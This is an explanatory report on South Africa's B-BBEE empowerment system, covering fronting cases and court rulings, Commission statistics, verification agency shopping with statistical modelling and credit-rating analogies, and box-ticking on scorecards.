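Sand Shifters is a group of companies that sells sand and bricks to builders. In June 2019 a man acting for a local business forum accused it of fronting. The Commission suspected, among other things, that the group had created an "opportunistic intermediary", a company placed between the buyer and the real supplier to collect B-BBEE points. The Commission issued its final findings against three of the companies in June 2021, almost a year after the regulations' deadline of one year from the complaint.

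In *Sand Shifters Africa v Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Commission*, decided in October 2023, Judge Motha of the High Court of South Africa set aside the Commission's findings because of its delay. The Commission had blamed the Covid-19 lockdown and an office move, and admitted that it had forgotten to ask for more time. Motha wondered whether the delay came from incompetence or from a deliberate plan to frustrate the Act. He condemned fronting in his opening lines as a weapon of "erstwhile oppressors", but the parties had agreed to argue only procedural points, so he heard no argument on whether the companies were fronts.

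Sasol Oil had won the same way in 2022. In that case the Commission had asked for a two-month extension, to September 2018, but did not produce its findings until October 2019. Motha also disagreed with the CRRC ruling on the status of findings. He held that the findings directly affect a company's rights, so companies can challenge them under the statute on fair administrative decisions.

In all four disputes, the accusation came from insiders, a rival or local business people. None began with a verifier noticing a problem while checking a scorecard.

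### What the regulator's numbers mean

Between 2016 and October 2020, the Commission received 822 complaints, of which 687 (84%) concerned fronting and 70 concerned false certificates, according to the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Trade, Industry and Competition on cases of fronting*. Its headline refers to "more than 680 cases of fronting", but these were complaints, and the Commission had not upheld them all.

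By the end of the 2020/21 financial year the total had reached 909. The Commission had issued findings in 423 of these cases and had declined to investigate 276. Some of the findings cleared the company, so fewer than 423 found fronting. A further 22 cases ended in settlements, in which companies paid black partners about R105 million, or an average of R4.8 million per case. Those partners may have gained more from a settlement than they would have from a conviction.

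Complaint totals can't show how common fronting is, because a complaint requires someone who knows about the scheme, objects to it and is willing to speak. The department's statement lists "willing black participants" among the recurring patterns, and someone content to lend their name for a monthly fee has no reason to complain. Others may not know that a company is using their names. Totals can also be too high, because a competitor may complain without good grounds and two people may report the same company, as happened with at least two firms on the Commission's list of completed investigations for 2020/21. The annual number of complaints fell from 243 in 2019/20 to 145 in 2020/21, but 2020/21 was also the first year of the pandemic, so the drop is weak evidence that companies changed their behaviour.

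The register of large ownership deals gives a better basis for an estimate, because companies must file every deal worth R25 million or more, whether or not anybody complains. By the end of 2020/21, they had filed 528 deals and the Commission had registered 380. It found that 113 of those 380, or 30%, failed the ownership test, and referred them for investigation after the companies did not fix them. In 2020/21 alone, companies filed 52 deals and the Commission referred three, which it took as a sign that the quality of deals was improving.

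The 30% suggests that problems with the substance of ownership were common among large deals in those years, even those the parties had filed with the regulator. But it isn't a rate of fronting. It counts suspected cases, judged by a regulator whose findings courts have sometimes overturned, and it leaves out small deals and any that companies failed to file. A deal can also fail the ownership test because of bad drafting.

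The Commission did not have the staff to pursue them all. In 2020/21 it had filled 20 of its 113 approved posts, though it had also taken on 19 former interns as administrative clerks. It had filled six of the 17 posts in investigation and enforcement, and none of the eight in legal support and prosecutions. It received 24 new complaints that year for each filled investigation post, on top of the backlog. The consultancy DNA Economics found that the Commission had 45% of the budget and 16% of the staff it needed, but still finished 74% of complaints within 12 months. Delays in the remaining quarter matter more since the Sasol Oil and Sand Shifters rulings, because a company can now defeat a finding for being late without answering its substance.

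By October 2020 the Commission had finalised 386 cases and referred only seven of them to the police and prosecutors. It had also gone to court in seven cases, to stop a breach of the Act or obtain some other remedy.

Buyers may never hear of a finding against a supplier. The Act forbids the Commission to publish a finding until any court review is over or the deadline for seeking one has passed. If the Commission refers a case to the police or prosecutors, it must also stay silent until they bring charges. The rule protects companies from damaging accusations untested in court, but it also lets a prosecutor's inaction keep the most serious findings secret while the company goes on using its certificate.

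### Shares bought on credit

Many black investors pay for their shares with a loan from the seller, known as vendor finance, and receive no dividends for years. These deals can look like fronting, but apartheid prevented most black families from building capital, and a policy that recognised only cash buyers would mainly help people who are already rich. In the Commission's analysis, sellers financed over 30% of deals, banks about 18% and government funds 2.8%.

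Suppose Rooikrans is worth R80 million, and its owners sell 25% to a group of black investors for R20 million. The owners lend the investors the whole price at 10% interest, and all dividends on the shares go towards the loan. The company's profit stays at R10 million a year.

| | Rooikrans pays out all its profit | Rooikrans pays out half its profit |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' dividends in the first year | R2.5 million | R1.25 million |
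| Interest in the first year | R2 million | R2 million |
| Debt after one year | R19.5 million | R20.75 million |
| If nothing changes | Investors clear the debt in 17 years | Debt keeps growing |

The investors receive no cash for many years in either version. In the left-hand column they are slowly buying a quarter of a company, much as a landlord uses rent to pay off a mortgage. The right-hand column could be a trap, depending on what Rooikrans does with the profit it keeps. If the shares gain 5% in the first year, they will be worth R21 million against a debt of R20.75 million, and the investors will be R250,000 better off. If the shares do not gain value, the debt will exceed their value by more each year, while the company continues to claim the investors as owners.

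Missing dividends alone therefore don't prove fronting. The Act compares what black people receive with what the legal documents promise and what somebody in their position could reasonably expect. An investor who agreed in writing to put dividends towards a loan has not lost a promised payment. The Commission looks for other signs alongside missing dividends, such as reduced voting rights and repeated refinancing that leaves investors with too much debt ever to own the shares. A fair deal would let them vote, see the accounts and reach full ownership under realistic forecasts. The scorecard also offers some protection, because its minimum for net value is based on what the stake is worth after debt.

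### Trusts whose beneficiaries own nothing

Companies also transfer shares to trusts for the benefit of workers or communities. Trusts featured in 148 of the 528 large deals that companies had filed by the end of 2020/21. A beneficiary may not know that the trust exists. That isn't proof of fronting, because a trust can pay for a child's schooling without the child knowing where the money came from. But people who don't know about a trust can't notice when it stops paying. The department also reports that some schemes have listed participants who do not exist.

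The workers in the High Court of South Africa's *Peri Formwork Scaffolding Engineering (Pty) Ltd v Broad-Based Black Economic and Others* (2024) made the opposite mistake. They sincerely believed that they were part-owners of Peri, a scaffolding company, but they had no shares to claim. Peri had set up an employee trust as part of its empowerment programme. Nine employees went on strike in 2017, partly to demand a 20% shareholding through the trust, and Peri dismissed them for misconduct. They then asked the Commission for their shares.

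The trust held 51% of a company that held 20% of Peri's parent, giving it an indirect interest of about 10% in Peri. It was a discretionary trust, so no employee had a right to anything until the trustees decided who would receive money and how much. A worker who resigned, retired, lost the job or died before the trustees fixed the list of people entitled to share in the capital stopped being a beneficiary.

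The Commission argued that this was "nothing else but fronting", because black workers would benefit only at the trustees' discretion and only while they kept their jobs. Peri replied that it had chosen to empower its own staff rather than make a few wealthy people richer. Its design has some merit, because if every departing worker took some of the shares, there would soon be few left for new ones, whereas a trust can go on supporting whoever works there.

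In April 2024 the court set aside the finding of fronting. The Commission had wrongly treated the workers as indirect shareholders, and its lawyers did not defend the finding on its merits. But the court also refused Peri's request for a declaration that the trust complied with the objectives of the Act. The judgment therefore does not rule out employee trusts of this kind, but it does not approve this one. The trustees' payments to black workers over the years would be better evidence than the wording of the trust deed.

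## Choosing, buying or influencing the verifier

A large company's ownership scheme goes before a verification agency long before any court sees it. The company usually picks the agency and pays its fee, so it can try to raise its level by changing who does the marking instead of improving the work. People often call all such conduct "shopping", but the word covers practices that need different remedies. In these examples, Rooikrans deserves Level 5 and wants Level 4:

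| Practice | What happens | Is the agency dishonest? | Evidence under B-BBEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a lenient agency | Rooikrans hires the agency with the most generous reading of the codes | Not necessarily | Trade accounts, no data |
| Showing only the best result | Rooikrans gets three ratings and shows customers the highest | No | None |
| Softening | The agency settles doubtful points in Rooikrans's favour to keep it as a client | Yes | One case that comes close |
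| Buying | Rooikrans pays for a level that nobody has verified | Yes | A general statement by the regulator |
| Forging | Rooikrans makes or alters a certificate itself | No agency takes part | Complaints, some with named parties |

The strict definition of rating shopping covers only two practices, picking a lenient agency and showing the best result. These are also the hardest to police because neither requires anyone to lie.

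### How SANAS accredits agencies

Verification agencies were operating before they were accredited. *Long walk to a BEE stamp* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports that all 41 full members of their trade association were still waiting for accreditation. Kevin Lester, who owned an empowerment consultancy, complained that agencies came close to "marking their own work". One had charged the public broadcaster R1.5 million to verify its supplier database, and had then verified the broadcaster itself. The head of the agency Empowerdex, who like Lester had a commercial interest in the matter, replied that firms left to assess themselves would score themselves liberally.

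According to Engineering News' *Plan to do away with BEE agencies ‘ridiculous’*, a deputy minister later accused the agencies of issuing certificates indiscriminately, and the trade department planned to become the only issuer. Private agencies remained, and SAnews' *Steenhuisen to address SANAS’s 30th Anniversary celebrations* (2026) describes SANAS as still the only national body that accredits them.

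SANAS sets out its requirements in *Accreditation of B-BBEE Rating Agencies* (R47-03, 2020). An agency applies in writing, SANAS assesses it on site, and the agency has six months to correct any failings. Once accredited, the agency must visit each client, check a documented sample of records and interview enough black employees to be confident in the evidence. Someone outside the verification team must make the final decision.

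SANAS concedes that the client's fee is "a potential threat to impartiality", and lists a client's threat to replace the agency as a form of intimidation. Its main safeguards are these:

- An agency and its owners may not hold a substantial stake in a client.
- An agency may not verify a firm that it also advises, and staff who have advised a firm must wait four years before helping to verify it.
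- The client must pay the agency directly, not through a consultant.
- An agency may not receive a client's enterprise development money.

These rules remove side interests, but the client can still take next year's fee to another agency. SANAS tells agencies to examine their sources of income, yet it does not cap the share that may come from one client or limit how often a client may change agency. Agencies must publish the levels they grant, which would expose a firm with two current certificates. But a client could abandon a disappointing draft without leaving a public trace. Clients also learn in advance who is on the verification team and may object to any member, although the agency only has to act on valid objections.

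The government's older rules are stricter on paper. The ethics section of acts.co.za's *Verification Manual* requires an agency to turn down or stop an engagement if it can't reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. But the agency judges this itself, and it loses the fee if it decides against the engagement.

The Department of Trade and Industry's *Draft Statement 005 of 2017 for 60 Day Public Commentary* (2017) repeated the impartiality principles and proposed making a unit in the ministry the regulator of verification professionals. Agencies without at least 51% black ownership and a rating of Level 3 or better would have automatically lost accreditation. The most useful proposal against gaming would have required agencies to upload every certificate, with the data behind it, to a central portal. If an agency reissued a certificate, the original would stay on the portal,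 so anyone with access could see whether the score had changed.

### Reporting a paying client

The Act requires verifiers to report fronting, and R47-03 doesn't repeat this duty. *Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Commission (“Commission”) finalises its first case*, by the law firm Werksmans, says the duty in effect enlists agencies in the fight against fronting.

Verifiers are reluctant to report a client because they would probably lose its business. A company can be guilty of fronting if its managers ought to have known about it, but a verifier has to report only what they have become aware of, so an agency that asks fewer questions has less to report. SANAS's confidentiality rules also require an agency to tell a client before making a legally required disclosure of its information, unless the law forbids telling the client. Read literally, this rule would give a company suspected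 of fronting a warning before the police heard about it.

The B-BBEE Commission's *Findings and Recommendations in the Matter of Gadifele Mashabathaka and Another* shows how the duty can fail. Two black shareholders who together owned most of Planet Waves 237 complained about the company's verifier, Amax SA. They said they had received no economic benefit from the company and that Amax knew it. The man who signed the certificates also ran a related practice that did the company's accounts.

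The Commission found no tangible proof that Amax had colluded with the company, but said the failure to report might be an offence. It also found that Amax had once certified the company as having no black ownership when the true figure was 60%, because the signatory had not asked for the documents. That mistake hurt the client's score, so careless verification does not always favour the paying client. Amax agreed to apologise, pay refunds and have its past certificates independently audited, and the Commission said it would take the matter no further if Amax complied.

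### Bought and forged certificates

The clearest official claim that certificates are for sale came from the Commission in 2020, when it said that some non-compliant firms had "simply bought" a good status from unscrupulous agencies, according to the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition. The statement named no agency or buyer and gave no number. The 70 complaints about falsified certificates don't show how many were sold, because they are allegations rather than findings and the category doesn't separate certificates sold by a corrupt agency from those forged by a firm.

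Individual cases give some idea of what the total includes. The fishing company Oceana complained to the B-BBEE Commission that SCD Systems had submitted a fraudulent certificate to win a contract. The certificate described the business as 100% black-owned, but its owner was a white woman. In the B-BBEE Commission's *Thulani Goodwill Mbatha // Digit Media Holdings (Pty) Ltd & Others*, a company created as a front had used an invalid certificate to pitch for work. The remedies included getting a certificate from an accredited agency.

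A certificate can be invalid without being fake. The Commission began publishing a list of invalid certificates in 2018, but according to SAnews' *BEE Commission sets the record straight* (2018), it had not found the listed firms guilty of anything. Some may have paid for a certificate when the law required only an affidavit.

A buyer can catch a forgery by asking the named agency whether it issued the certificate. That check doesn't work on a certificate that somebody bought, because the agency will confirm it.

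### Two agencies that the Commission disciplined

The first case the Commission completed was against a verifier. In January 2018 it issued findings against SAB&T BEE Services, an agency part-owned by an audit firm. LEX Africa's *Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Commission (“Commission”) finalises its first case* (2018) explains what the agency had done for Verve, a marketing company.

Verve had no black owners, so it would have dropped from Level 4 to Level 5 under the ownership minimum in the stricter codes that were about to apply. SAB&T reused the financial statements from Verve's 2014/15 certificate for 2015/16, which kept Verve at Level 4 for another nine months. Verve's customers could therefore keep counting all their spending with it instead of 80%. SAB&T argued that it had done what Verve asked, but the Commission rejected this defence.

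This is the closest recorded case to an agency softening its judgement for a client. But there is no sign that Verve threatened to leave, or that it had chosen SAB&T for its leniency. The audit that the Commission recommended would have helped here, because finding many clients with recycled accounts would suggest that the agency was offering leniency as a service.

SAnews' *B-BBEE Commission cracks the whip on non-compliance* (2018) reported that SAB&T apologised publicly and agreed to refund every client it had verified in the same way. The refund is an odd remedy because it returns money to the firms that benefited, apparently including the one that asked for the favour, and gives nothing to competitors that may have lost work to them. LEX Africa noted that the findings did not address whether Verve was liable.

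BEE Matrix, the next agency to face findings, came to the B-BBEE Commission's attention through two certificates it had issued. One was for a micro enterprise that needed only an affidavit. The other, reissued to an engineering firm, had no issue or expiry dates and was based on a construction code that the government had repealed almost six months earlier. The Commission warned the agency before beginning a formal investigation in June 2017. BEE Matrix then said it had issued the micro enterprise's certificate for free, which the Commission found to be false.

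The Commission proposed that SANAS visit and audit BEE Matrix. The agency instead gave up its accreditation and agreed to stay out of verification for five years. The Commission also looked at the agency's own 45% black shareholding, and told it to set out the black shareholder's voting rights and role on the board more clearly.

The findings describe an agency that sold an unnecessary product and did careless work, and the Commission said only that this "may" have been misrepresentation. They don't show that either client got a higher level than it deserved. Neither SAB&T nor BEE Matrix would face prosecution as long as it carried out the recommendations, although Werksmans pointed out that the Act gives the Commission no discretion to hold back suspected crimes in this way.

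### Novus, Caxton and the suspended agency

Novus and Caxton are rival South African printers. In June 2019 Caxton learned that it had lost a contract because Novus had a better B-BBEE level. The agency Express Verification Services (EVS) had rated Novus at Level 3 in December 2018 and at Level 1 five months later, while Caxton stayed at Level 4. Caxton complained to the Commission and went to court. BusinessLive's *Broad-based BEE* (2019) called the lawsuit unprecedented and described oversight of the system as "rather haphazard".

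The details come from the judgment in *Caxton and CPT Publishers and Printers v Novus Holdings Limited* (Fortuin, 2022). EVS dated the Level 1 certificate 16 May 2019. SANAS suspended EVS's accreditation the next day, and EVS sent out the final certificate on 7 June. (The judgment dates the suspension to May 2020, but this must be a slip, because it also gives September 2019 as the end of the suspension.) Caxton argued that a suspended agency could not issue a valid certificate, and that EVS had also miscalculated Novus's black ownership.

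EVS answered that it had made its decision on 16 May, when it sent Novus a preliminary report with the same ownership score. A digital forensics expert confirmed the date of that report. EVS admitted errors but denied colluding with Novus to inflate the score. In December 2019 EVS withdrew the certificate and asked Novus to notify everyone who had traded with Novus on the basis of the certificate. Caxton said Novus showed no intention of doing so.

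The court dismissed Caxton's case in March 2022. Fortuin held that the court should not decide questions the Commission was still investigating, so nobody has ruled on whether the ownership score was right. By then the investigation had lasted more than two and a half years, and courts have thrown out other findings that missed the one-year deadline.

The judge also observed that Novus would have outranked Caxton anyway, at Level 3 under its old certificate or Level 2 under a later one from another agency, aBEErate. That argument doesn't cover the period between 30 May 2019, when the old certificate expired, and 12 December, when aBEErate issued the new one. During that time, Novus appears to have had only the disputed certificate.

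Novus had used three agencies for six certificates since 2017. Changing verifiers is legal, and these changes don't prove that Novus was looking for a lenient one. Caxton itself had suggested that Novus try another agency, and aBEErate gave Novus a lower level than EVS had.

### Shopping for an interpretation

The BEE Chamber's trade article *Forum Shopping Making the ‘glass slipper’ fit* (2021) gives the most specific description of firms seeking out a lenient reading of a rule. A company asks a consultant or agency how to interpret a rule, dislikes the answer, and asks another. When it gets the answer it wanted, it bases its claim on that. If challenged, it can say that it relied on a qualified adviser. The article names no companies and gives no figures, so it can't show how often this happens.

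The tactic works only if verifiers disagree. Keith Levenstein, the consultant whose complaint led to the SAB&T case, told Engineering News that different agencies, and even different people in the same agency, "award vastly differing points". He had complained about this hundreds of times. He offered no measurements, and he sold advice to companies trying to make sense of the system.

### What choice does to an honest score

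Disagreement between agencies is enough to inflate scores, even if every agency is honest and competent. Suppose each agency makes independent errors, as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two ratings of the same firm will then differ by about 11.3 points on average, which puts the higher one about 5.6 points above their midpoint. The midpoint is right on average, so a firm that shows only the higher rating overstates its score by about 5.6 points.

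More ratings make the effect larger. The last column of this table is for a firm that deserves 75 points, the bottom of Level 5, and wants the 80 it needs for Level 4:

| Ratings obtained | Average overstatement of the best one | Chance that the best one is 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 5.6 points | 52% |
| 3 | 8.5 points | 67% |
| 5 | 11.6 points | 84% |

A firm that keeps buying ratings until one reaches 80 would need just over three ratings on average. The same calculation applies to an AI developer that commissions several audits and publishes one.

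The standard deviation of 10 points is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far B-BBEE agencies disagree. The overstatement is proportional to the standard deviation, so at 4 points the best of three ratings would be only 3.4 points too high on average. The overstatement also shrinks if agencies tend to make the same mistakes. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces it from 8.5 points to 6.0. A customer who knew that a firm had obtained three ratings could subtract the expected excess, but the firm has no reason to tell anyone.

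A firm can get the same effect without hiding any ratings by picking a lenient agency. If five agencies differ consistently in their generosity, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, a firm that knows which is the most generous gains 11.6 points on average from a single rating. Requiring firms to disclose every rating they obtain would catch those that show only their best result, but it would not stop firms from choosing a lenient agency.

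Even a firm that uses only one randomly chosen agency can get an inflated score, because it can challenge the result. SANAS requires agencies to hear appeals, and a client will appeal a score that is too low but not one that is too high. If agencies' errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, and firms got every underestimate corrected but kept quiet about every overestimate, scores would be 4.0 points too high on average. EVS's rating of Novus became final because Novus did not challenge it. The complaint came from a competitor, which saw the certificate only after losing the contract.

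### Credit ratings

Economists have studied this problem for longer in credit ratings, where companies that sell bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which every agency is honest and the seller publishes only the ratings it likes. When an asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the seller gains little from shopping. As assets become more complex, the ratings differ more and the best one becomes more misleading, provided investors don't allow for the selection. By that logic, shopping for a B-BBEE rating should help a company most where the evidence is hardest to interpret, such as ownership through layers of trusts, and least where a verifier only has to add up invoices.

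In *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012), agencies can also inflate their ratings. An agency in the model weighs the fee from an inflated rating against the damage to its reputation if investors find out. Competition can make matters worse because it gives the seller more ratings to choose from. Agencies are most likely to inflate ratings when many investors take them on trust. Unlike those investors, B-BBEE customers gain from a supplier's inflated level, so a reputation for strictness may not bring an agency any business.

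Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied what happened in practice when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's in American corporate bonds. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare the older agencies' ratings across industries where competition had increased by different amounts. Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies' ratings were higher, matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. If the higher ratings had reflected safer companies, the predictions should not have got worse.

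The result is disputed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings after controlling for those differences.

More direct evidence comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds that banks divide into slices of different risk. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the agency's main model. The agency often allowed a larger top-rated slice than the model implied, and the deals with the biggest adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. We can't tell from the data why analysts made the adjustments, but the adjustments did not add useful information.

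### Vehicle emissions tests

Car exhaust testing may be the closest match to B-BBEE verification. The driver picks the garage, pays the fee and wants a pass, while the people who breathe the fumes have no say. Hubbard (2002) found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that Californian drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues (2013) examined whether garages respond to this, using 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages also appeared to use leniency to win business. Garages can be lenient without taking bribes. A tester who knows that a failed driver can go elsewhere can repeat the test or give a borderline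 car the benefit of the doubt.

New York limits what garages can charge, which pushes them to compete on leniency instead of price. Verification agencies can compete on price, so they may face less pressure to be lenient. But one large corporate client is worth far more to an agency than one driver is to a garage.

Researchers could run a similar study in South Africa. The *Verification Manual* already requires accredited agencies to enter the information behind each certificate on a government portal. A researcher with access could check whether firms' scores rise more in years when they change agency than in other years, and whether firms that have just missed a level are the most likely to switch. An unusual number of scores just above 80 at particular agencies would be another warning sign. Some firms will have really improved in the same year they changed agency, so a rise after one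 switch would prove little, but a consistent pattern across thousands of certificates would be hard to explain by real improvement alone.

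## Box-ticking: points earned without the intended change

Box-ticking means earning points through measures that are real and permitted but do little for the goal. Even a strict verification agency has to award points for a training course that took place, whether or not anybody learned anything. Unlike a fronting company, which has something to hide, such as a shareholder without a vote, a box-ticking company can open all its files to an inspector.

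Suppose Rooikrans finds in the last month of its financial year that it is short of skills points. It sends forty black employees on a two-day course in workplace communication, pays the invoice and files the attendance register. The course is real and the claim for points is truthful, but the training doesn't equip any of the employees for a better-paid job.

### Certificates that change little

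Organisational researchers call a related pattern "decoupling", when an organisation formally adopts a practice without changing its daily work. They have looked for it among holders of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that more than 300,000 organisations held by 2014. The standard requires a site to set environmental goals, write procedures and review its results. It sets no limit on pollution, so a site can pass its audit with manuals that the operators rarely open.

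A survey of all the American certificate holders found that sites implemented the standard very differently, and that these differences affected their environmental results. Other research found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified sites, although how well sites implemented the standard did matter. One would expect this if careful and careless sites hold the same certificate.

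Customers can narrow the gap. Among ISO-certified firms in China, compliance depended on what customers preferred, how closely they monitored the firms and what penalties the firms expected from them. This is discouraging for B-BBEE, where customers have little reason to check how a supplier earned its level.

### Which points companies collect

In 2020 companies stood at 90% on socio-economic development, the element for community projects, while black people owned 31% of the economy, according to the B-BBEE Commission. Side by side, the figures suggest that companies gave to charity instead of sharing ownership. But they measure different things. The 31% is an estimate of how much black people own. The 90% seems to be progress towards a scorecard target, though the Commission's presentation does not define it. The target for ownership is only 25% plus one vote, so on the scorecard's own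 terms the average for ownership was already past the mark. (It slipped below 30% the next year, as BET's *South African Black Business Ownership Falls Below 30 Percent* reported.)

A fairer comparison uses the share of available points that companies earn in each element. Dreyer, Viviers and Mans-Kemp (2021), in *Reflecting on compliance with Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment codes of good practice*, collected these scores for 379 companies on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange (JSE), under older codes that had seven elements:

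| Element | Main target in the 2007 codes | 2004 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic development | 1% of after-tax profit | 22% | 82% | 109% |
| Preferential procurement | 50–70% of spending | 24% | 70% | 87% |
| Enterprise development | 3% of after-tax profit | 23% | 81% | 84% |
| Ownership | 25% plus one vote | 37% | 77% | 82% |
| Skills development | 3% of payroll | 36% | 47% | 67% |
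| Management control | 40–50% of directors and top managers | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| Employment equity | 43–68% of junior to senior managers | 26% | 42% | 44% |

The elements with the highest scores in 2015 mostly require a company to spend money or change suppliers, while the two with the lowest scores require it to change who runs the business. A company could earn full marks for socio-economic development by spending 1% of its profit, or R100,000 a year on a profit of R10 million. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that some companies concentrated on the "easiest" elements to impress outsiders, but they did not test anyone's motives.

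Part of the rise over time comes from a change in the sample. The agency Empowerdex supplied scores for about 200 companies a year until 2009, and then for only about 100 of the most empowered. That change can't explain why the elements differ so much within 2015. The score above 100% may come from sector codes that offer extra points. Socio-economic development carries nine points instead of the usual five on the certificate of a state development bank, DBSA (2024).

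The order had changed little by 2023. Socio-economic development reached 135% of its target that year, according to the Commission's study of 28,131 certificates, summarised in Polity's *Report reveals measurable, but uneven progress on South Africa's transformation goals* (2026). Enterprise and supplier development earned 66% of its points, skills just over 60% and management control about 54%, with no real progress since 2018. Ownership averaged 21.4 points, or 86% of the 25 available on the general scorecard.

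An ownership score of 86% does not mean that black people own 86% of the business sector. A 2021 survey for the insurer Sanlam found an almost identical score but concluded that less than a quarter of the sector was black-owned, as quoted by TimesLIVE (2021).

The ownership score is high even though a quarter of a company is expensive, which is some evidence against the idea that companies simply buy the cheapest points. But the owners can sell that quarter on credit, in one transaction, and go on choosing the managers. Van de Rheede quotes the Commission's own observation that "shareholders appear to have limited influence in driving transformation at management levels".

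State bodies show the opposite pattern to JSE companies. In the Commission's 2020 figures, JSE companies stood at 93% for socio-economic development and 28% for management control, while state bodies stood at 33% and 65.8%. Each group may be collecting the points it finds easiest to earn.

The Commission's reports give different figures for the same years, so change is best tracked within a single report. Its presentation to Parliament put socio-economic development at 71% in 2018 and 68% in 2019, but its later study shows that element above target throughout. For skills in 2018, one gives 49% and the other over 60%. Different samples or definitions could account for this.

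### Reluctance or difficulty

Van de Rheede gives one of two rival explanations for low management scores, "opportunity hoarding", in which people in senior jobs reserve those jobs for their own racial group. A company where this happens can make up the missing points by giving more to community projects, because the scorecard sets no minimum score for management control.

*The microeconomic costs and benefits of B-BBEE regulations* (Steenkamp and MacKay, 2026) argues that legal pressure can't fill senior posts because schools produce too few skilled people. Steenkamp and MacKay run the consultancies Codera Analytics and XA Global Trade Advisors.

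Both explanations could be true, in different companies. The supply argument is weaker than it was twenty years ago, because someone who left school at 18 in 1994 was 47 by 2023, old enough to run a company. It still has some force, because poor schooling continued after apartheid ended.

Employers also report the race of their managers under a separate law, which gives an independent check on the scores. In the figures that Van de Rheede reproduces, black people's share of top management rose from 13% in 1999 to 31% in 2019, and their share of senior management, the level below, rose from 19% to 43%. We can't tell from these figures how much of this large change B-BBEE caused.

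Scores have sometimes risen while black representation fell. Between 2011 and 2015, the average management control score of the companies studied by Dreyer and colleagues rose from 56% to 61%, while black people's share of top management across all reporting employers fell from 31% to 28%. This is only a warning sign, because the two sets of employers differ. The share also dropped so abruptly after 2013 that the cause may be a change in which employers reported.

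### Points that outlast the effort

The DBSA certificate also shows how old the conduct behind a level can be. It covers the year to 31 March 2023, but the agency issued it in March 2024 and it stayed valid until March 2025. A customer could rely on it almost two years after the last payment counted towards it.

A payment on the last day of the measured year can earn as many points as one on the first. A company can leave its spending until the final weeks and then buy whatever a supplier can invoice quickly. Verification agencies already see the invoices, so they could report how much of a client's annual training budget was spent in the last month.

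Another part of the certificate concerns the Youth Employment Service, through which companies give unemployed young people a year of work experience. Companies that meet its targets can rise by one or two B-BBEE levels. To meet the basic condition on the certificate, a company must reach its target number of placements and then "absorb" 2.5% of the participants, which means giving them lasting work. A company that takes on 40 people needs to absorb one. The other 39 still earn a year's wages and a reference, so they benefit even at that minimum. But a customer who takes the higher level as a sign of permanent jobs would be badly misled.

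Complaints about box-ticking are common but mostly general. In an article on Sanlam's 2023 survey, Fin24 (2023) quoted a commentator named Masilele as saying "we are still ticking boxes". Remarks like this show that people in business suspect the practice, but not how many companies do it or which points they earn that way.

### Minimum scores

The codes guard against box-ticking mainly through 40% minimums on the priority elements. A large company that misses any of these minimums drops one level.

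The penalty can have little effect. A company that does no training but earns full marks and every bonus elsewhere has 95 points, which is Level 2. The penalty drops it to Level 3, where its customers can still count 110% of what they pay it. Losing a level matters far more lower down, where a fall from Level 7 to Level 8 cuts recognition from 50% to 10%. The companies best able to afford training therefore face the least pressure to provide it.

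The evidence that the minimums work is weak. They took effect with the revised codes in 2015. Between 2013 and 2023, the average score for skills rose from 17% to over 60% of the available points, and that for enterprise and supplier development rose from 19% to 66%. But management control also improved until 2018, without a minimum. The number of companies in the Commission's data also grew, so the 2013 and 2023 averages describe different groups. The listed companies that Dreyer and colleagues studied already had 70% for skills in 2013.

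Soon after the change, the Commission described performance on the priority elements as "not satisfactory", according to Engineering News' *BBBEE Commission report shows little progress year-on-year on transformation*.

For a better test, the Commission could count how often companies lose a level each year, which certificates record under the "discounting principle", and check whether scores cluster just above 40%. Clustering would show that companies respond to the minimum and that many stop there.

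### Staying below a size limit

Size limits let a company avoid most of the scorecard by staying small. A firm with no black shareholders gets Level 4 automatically while its revenue is R10 million or less. Suppose such a firm has revenue of R9.8 million and is offered an order worth R500,000. At a 10% margin, the order would earn R50,000 in profit, but it would also raise revenue to R10.3 million, and the firm would then need a verified scorecard. If complying costs 1% of revenue, the firm would spend R103,000 on compliance, more than it would earn from the order.

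The firm could also accept the order and ignore the scorecard, but it would fall from Level 4 to non-compliant, and its customers could no longer count their spending with it towards their own scores. It could instead send the invoice after its financial year ends. A firm with majority black ownership doesn't face this problem until its revenue passes R50 million.

The 1% comes from Steenkamp and MacKay's survey of 126 firms, published in June 2026. Median annual costs ranged from R150,000 at Levels 7 and 8 to R2.7 million at Level 1, or between 1% and 1.5% of turnover. Some firms reported costs that exceeded their profit.

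These figures come from a survey by opponents of the policy in its current form, who acknowledge that their sample isn't fully representative. Some of the groups are tiny, with only about five firms (4% of respondents) at Levels 5 and 6. The costs also include training and support for suppliers, so some of the money reaches the people the policy is meant to help.

Steenkamp and MacKay say that costs are particularly high for firms approaching R10 million in revenue or 50 employees (the employee limit comes from employment equity law, not the B-BBEE codes). But they break down costs by B-BBEE level, not size, so the survey does not show this. They also note that the average registered business has shrunk by 82% since 1994. That decline began nine years before the B-BBEE Act, and a wave of very small new companies would also lower the average.

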